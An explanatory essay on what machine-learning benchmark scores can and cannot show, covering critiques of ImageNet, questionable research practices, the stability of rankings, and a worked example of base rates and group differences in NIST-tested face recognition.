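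Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) think researchers are wrong to treat ImageNet as a measure of visual ability in general. Their paper, *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, takes its title from a Sesame Street picture book in which the puppet Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world. He walks through "The Carrot Room" and "The Tall Hall" until he reaches a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outdoors. Fei-Fei Li, who led ImageNet's creation, similarly described it as an "attempt to map the entire world of objects", but no fixed collection can do that, however large.

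Critics object to ImageNet's choice of classes and pictures. They argue that a test of general vision would need some theory of what vision involves to decide what to include. ImageNet's makers instead took their categories from WordNet, which other people had built for other purposes. The pictures come mostly from a few countries. In the 2011 version, 45% came from the United States and about 1% from China. Searches in Hindi would have found very different pictures of weddings and spices.

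The same score can also be good enough for one task and too low for another. Raji and colleagues quote the machine-learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff, who pointed out that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, but someone who plans to eat a mushroom may want 99% or more.

They consider marketing the worst case. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its language model DeBERTa had beaten the human score on SuperGLUE, a set of eight English-language tasks, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI". Their example from image recognition is Baidu's rule-breaking on ImageNet.

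The argument is convincing against claims of general ability, but a finite sample can still support some conclusions. Pollsters can learn about millions of people by questioning a thousand because they know which population they want to describe and can sample it more or less at random. A benchmark score can support a claim about web photographs of 1,000 kinds of object in the same way, but not a claim about vision in general, because nobody can sample at random from everything a person might look at.

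*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) makes this distinction more precise using the theory of psychological tests. In its account, a score supports a conclusion only with further assumptions, and stronger conclusions need more of them. The table summarises how the paper applies this to ImageNet.

| Conclusion about a network | What has to be true | Support |
|---|---|---|
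| It will do as well on new pictures gathered in the same way | The test pictures are a large random sample, and nobody has fitted the network to them | Good, though researchers reused the same pictures for years |
| It will do as well on other image benchmarks | Scores hold up with other classes, sources and scoring rules | Poor for accuracy, good for the order of networks |
| It will do as well at image classification in general | The classes, pictures and scoring rule represent that task | Partial, because of the many dog breeds and the single label per picture |

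### How researchers produce and describe scores

Papers often blur these conclusions with their wording. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt give "generalisation" as an example. Technically, it means success on new examples of the same kind as the training examples, but many readers take it to mean success in new situations. They make a similar complaint about a paper that announced "dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer". The network had a low error rate on pictures like those in its training set, whereas dermatologists have to cope with unpredictable changes in the patients and conditions they see.

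A paper can also report a true score and attribute it to the wrong cause. Lipton and Steinhardt cite Gábor Melis and colleagues, who re-examined improvements that other researchers had attributed to new network designs and found that the gains had come from more careful tuning. When Melis's team tuned all the designs equally well, one that had hardly changed since 1997 scored highest. Lipton and Steinhardt picked their examples, including some from their own papers, to illustrate bad habits, so their essay doesn't show how common those habits are.

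*HARK Side of Deep Learning* (Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues, 2019) describes how wrong explanations get into print through HARKing, short for "hypothesising after the results are known". A team tries many changes to a network, keeps whatever raises the score, and then writes as if a theory had led to the change. Researchers jokingly call this "grad student descent", after gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights. The failed attempts usually stay unpublished, so other teams waste time repeating them.

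HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known) makes a paper's explanation less reliable than its score, but the score can be unreliable too. Trosten reports in *Questionable Practices in Methodological Deep Learning Research* that the random numbers used in training can change a network's result significantly, yet papers typically report a single training run. Gencoglu and colleagues propose that journals accept papers based on the question and the planned experiment, before the results are known. They also suspect that most researchers in effect tune their networks on the test set, though tests on ImageNetV2 gave little sign that this had done much harm on ImageNet.

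Benchmarks were originally meant to counter hype. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces them to DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which had funded a few famous AI laboratories for decades with little checking. Its managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work and relied partly on how confident a speaker seemed. In 1985 one of them, Allen Sears, proposed that teams compete for grants by running their programs on data they had not seen before.

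The first contest, in 1987, was in speech recognition and had two entrants. A statistical program, using an approach that linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering", narrowly beat one built on hand-written rules. The next year, with five more teams, the statistical program won easily, after years of argument had failed to settle which approach was better. Face recognition got its first common test in 1993. Until then, according to a government report that Raji and colleagues quote, there was "no method to make informed comparisons among various algorithms".

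Koch and Peterson think the field became narrower in exchange for this clarity. Early machine learning papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, so methods that learned from little data got credit for it. Tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced those plots. From 2013, publications on deep learning grew rapidly while those on other methods stagnated. When a record score is the way to get published, the safest plan is a small change to the method that holds the record.

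Publication counts can't separate this effect from researchers simply switching to deep networks because they worked better. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* describes the two as reinforcing each other. Benchmarks reward accuracy, at which large networks excel, and people have few other ways to judge these networks because it is hard to explain how they work.

### The case for rankings

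In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems), Moritz Hardt accepts nearly all the usual criticisms of benchmarks but still defends them. He writes that, by the rules of statistics, researchers should have kept their test sets locked away, but they put them online and competed on them for years. Benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". His explanation is that a network's accuracy rarely carries over from one collection of pictures to another, but the networks' ranking usually does.

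The preserved ranking on ImageNetV2 was weak evidence for this, because the two collections were so similar. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) therefore built ImageNot, a collection as different from ImageNet as they could make it. It also has 1,000 classes, with 1,000 pictures each, but none of the classes are in ImageNet. A program chose the pictures from a huge web collection by comparing their captions with dictionary definitions of the classes, and nobody checked the labels, so many of them are wrong.

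They then took nine network designs, from AlexNet to recent transformers, and trained each from scratch on the new pictures. To avoid biasing the results towards the ranking they expected, they fixed the tuning rules in advance and gave every design the same budget. The nine designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy ranged from about 40% for AlexNet to about 60% for the best network, compared with 57% and 85% on ImageNet. The best network was therefore about one and a half times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets.

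Wrong labels can lower networks' scores a lot without changing their order. Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong and no network ever matches a wrong one. Networks with true accuracies of 80% and 70% would then score 56% and 49%. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* recommends collecting only one label per picture when annotators are unreliable, which leaves more money for labelling other pictures. But the order can be wrong if one system has learned the mistakes in the labels and another has not. That probably happened with the weasels and ferrets, where GPT-4o overtook EVA-02 once an expert had corrected the labels.

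ImageNot makes a strong case that the ImageNet competition selected designs that are better at learning to classify pictures, including pictures of quite different things. However, it covers only nine designs, which Salaudeen and Hardt chose as milestones, so most differed clearly in accuracy. Some pairs were nearly tied on ImageNet, and training them again might have reversed their order.

The ranking also matters less on pictures from outside the web. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt retrained 19 ImageNet networks for six practical tasks. Among networks that scored above 70% on ImageNet, a score ten points higher was associated with a gain of about 2.9 points in classifying microscope images of proteins and 1.1 points in identifying animals in wildlife camera images. On the other four tasks, which included grading eye disease and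 finding melanoma, the gain was half a point or less.

One of those four, sorting satellite images, was so easy that the networks had little room to improve. That doesn't explain the result for eye disease, where varying the colours and positions of the training pictures raised the score by about three points on a scale of 100. A hospital that wanted better eye screening would have gained more from such changes than from adopting the latest network to top the ImageNet rankings.

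A benchmark ranking can justify choosing one network design over another for similar work, and it can support the claim that the field has made progress. It cannot show that the top-ranked system is good enough, because all the systems ranked may be inadequate. It also cannot show that a system is better than people, because the evidence that rankings are stable comes from comparing networks with each other.

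Hardt doubts that the rankings of today's general-purpose models are as stable. Developers train these models on much of the web, so one model's training data may include more material like the test than another's. He suggests training all of them on the same relevant examples before testing. Many leaderboards also combine dozens of tasks, and adding a weak model to such a leaderboard can change which model ranks first.

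Suppose a leaderboard ranks models by their average place over five tasks. Model A beats model B on three tasks and loses on two, so A averages 1.4 and B averages 1.6. Then model C joins. It comes last on the three tasks that A won, and finishes between B and A on the other two. A's average worsens to 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B takes the lead even though neither A nor B has changed and C ranks last overall.

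### Checking a claim about face recognition

Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend that a reader first write down the conclusion, then list the assumptions needed for the score to support it, look for evidence on each, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. For claims about image recognition, these assumptions mostly concern the task, the population, the metric, the human baseline, the test conditions and the cost of errors. Any of these that differs between the test and the claim needs its own evidence.

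In 2014 Facebook researchers reported that their face recognition network, DeepFace, had come close to human performance. On the Labeled Faces in the Wild test, it correctly judged whether two photos showed the same person for 97.35% of pairs, compared with 97.53% for people. The table compares that test with a use that the phrase "human-level face recognition" might suggest to a reader.

| | The 2014 test | Searching a crowd |
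|---|---|---|
| Task | decide whether two photographs show the same person | compare every passer-by with a list of wanted people |
| Population | famous people | whoever walks past |
| Metric | share of pairs judged correctly, when half of them match | wanted people missed, and other people flagged |
| Human baseline | people judging cropped photographs of the same pairs | officers watching the same crowd |
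| Conditions | published photographs | moving people, often badly lit or facing away |
| Cost of errors | both kinds count equally | a wanted person escapes, or police stop the wrong person |

None of the six match. The 97.53% baseline is odd even for the test itself, because it came from photographs cropped tightly around the face. In the same study, by Neeraj Kumar and colleagues, people scored 99.2% with the whole photograph. They still scored 94.3% when the researchers covered the face and left only what surrounded it, so people could do much of the test without recognising a face.

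The metric matters most in a crowd. Suppose 50,000 people pass a camera, ten of them are wanted, and the system raises one false alarm per 1,000 faces. If n people pass, w of them are wanted, h is the share of wanted people that the system finds and f is its false alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are correct = wh / (wh + (n − w)f).

Even if the system finds all ten, it also flags about 50 people who are not wanted (49,990 × 0.001). Only ten of the roughly 60 alarms, or 17%, are correct. Yet the system correctly ignores 99.9% of the passers-by who are not wanted, and a company could truthfully advertise that figure.

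Whether 50 false alarms are acceptable depends on what police do after an alert. If an officer compares the two photographs before acting, checking 60 alerts takes far less work than watching 50,000 faces. If police detain everyone the system flags, they detain five innocent people for each wanted one. A stricter threshold that allowed one false alarm per 10,000 faces would cut the false alarms to five, but the system would probably miss more of the wanted people.

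One false alarm per 1,000 faces may sound like a poor system, but it can come from a very good one. In March 2026, Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* covered NIST's test of matching pairs, which has more than 350 entries. An algorithm that ranked 112th on border photographs missed 1.08% of true matches at a threshold that allows one false match per million comparisons. In a crowd, however, the system compares each face with everyone on its list. If the list has N names and the comparisons are independent, the chance of a false alarm for one passer-by is

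1 − (1 − 0.000001)ᴺ.

For a list of 1,000 people, the chance that an innocent passer-by sets off an alarm is almost exactly one in 1,000, which gives the 50 false alarms. The 2014 test had too few pairs of different people, 3,000, to measure such a system. Even a system with a perfect score on those pairs could have had a false match rate of up to about one in 1,000. At that rate, 63% of innocent passers-by would set off an alarm when checked against a list of 1,000 names.

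### What the NIST results show

NIST's tests avoid several weaknesses of older benchmarks. Companies send in their software, and NIST runs it on photographs that the companies do not have. NIST also reports misses and false alarms separately. Its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) separates identification from investigation, and software that ranks first in one may not rank first in the other. Identification uses a threshold and has a false alarm rate. In investigation, the software returns its most similar candidates for every search, and a person looks through them.

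The progress is large. NIST reported that the best software failed in 0.2% of searches in its 2018 test, down from 4% in 2014. In 2024 the Japanese company NEC had a miss rate of 0.15%, or about one search in 670, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). In August 2026 the French company IDEMIA reported first place in all of NIST's mugshot searches, including one through a collection of 12 million people. ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026) adds that the company's software made over 40% fewer errors on visa photographs than its entry from the year before.

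These numbers are good evidence of how well the algorithms search official photographs, a task at which no person could compete, but weaker evidence of how well they identify faces in crowds. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, based the search test mainly on 26.6 million portraits taken in fairly well-controlled conditions, with three smaller sets of less controlled photographs. A police force that wants to identify people on a street needs to run a trial with its own cameras.

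Company announcements tend to put the rank first. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) says its results reaffirm its "leadership in trusted biometrics". ROC (2025) calls itself the leading American maker and mentions border checks and "massive investigative searches". Both companies did well in a demanding independent test, so their claims have some basis. But a rank doesn't show how far apart the entries are, and being the top American entry matters mainly to customers who have to buy American.

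An average can also hide large differences between groups of people. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. In 2019, NIST tested 189 algorithms on a different task, matching faces. When comparing pairs of faces, many of them produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for some groups as for others, with high rates for African and East Asian faces. Some of the most accurate search algorithms had similar false alarm rates for all the groups tested, so the differences were not inevitable.

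Suppose a tenth of the 50,000 passers-by belong to a group whose false alarm rate is ten times everyone else's, and the average is still one per 1,000. About 26 of the 50 false alarms then fall on those 5,000 people, and 24 on the other 45,000. The average would be the same if the alarms fell evenly. Companies have replaced most of the software that NIST tested in 2019, so those results can't be used to estimate the gap in a product on sale in 2026. A buyer needs each group's false alarm rate for the current version, measured at the threshold the buyer will use.
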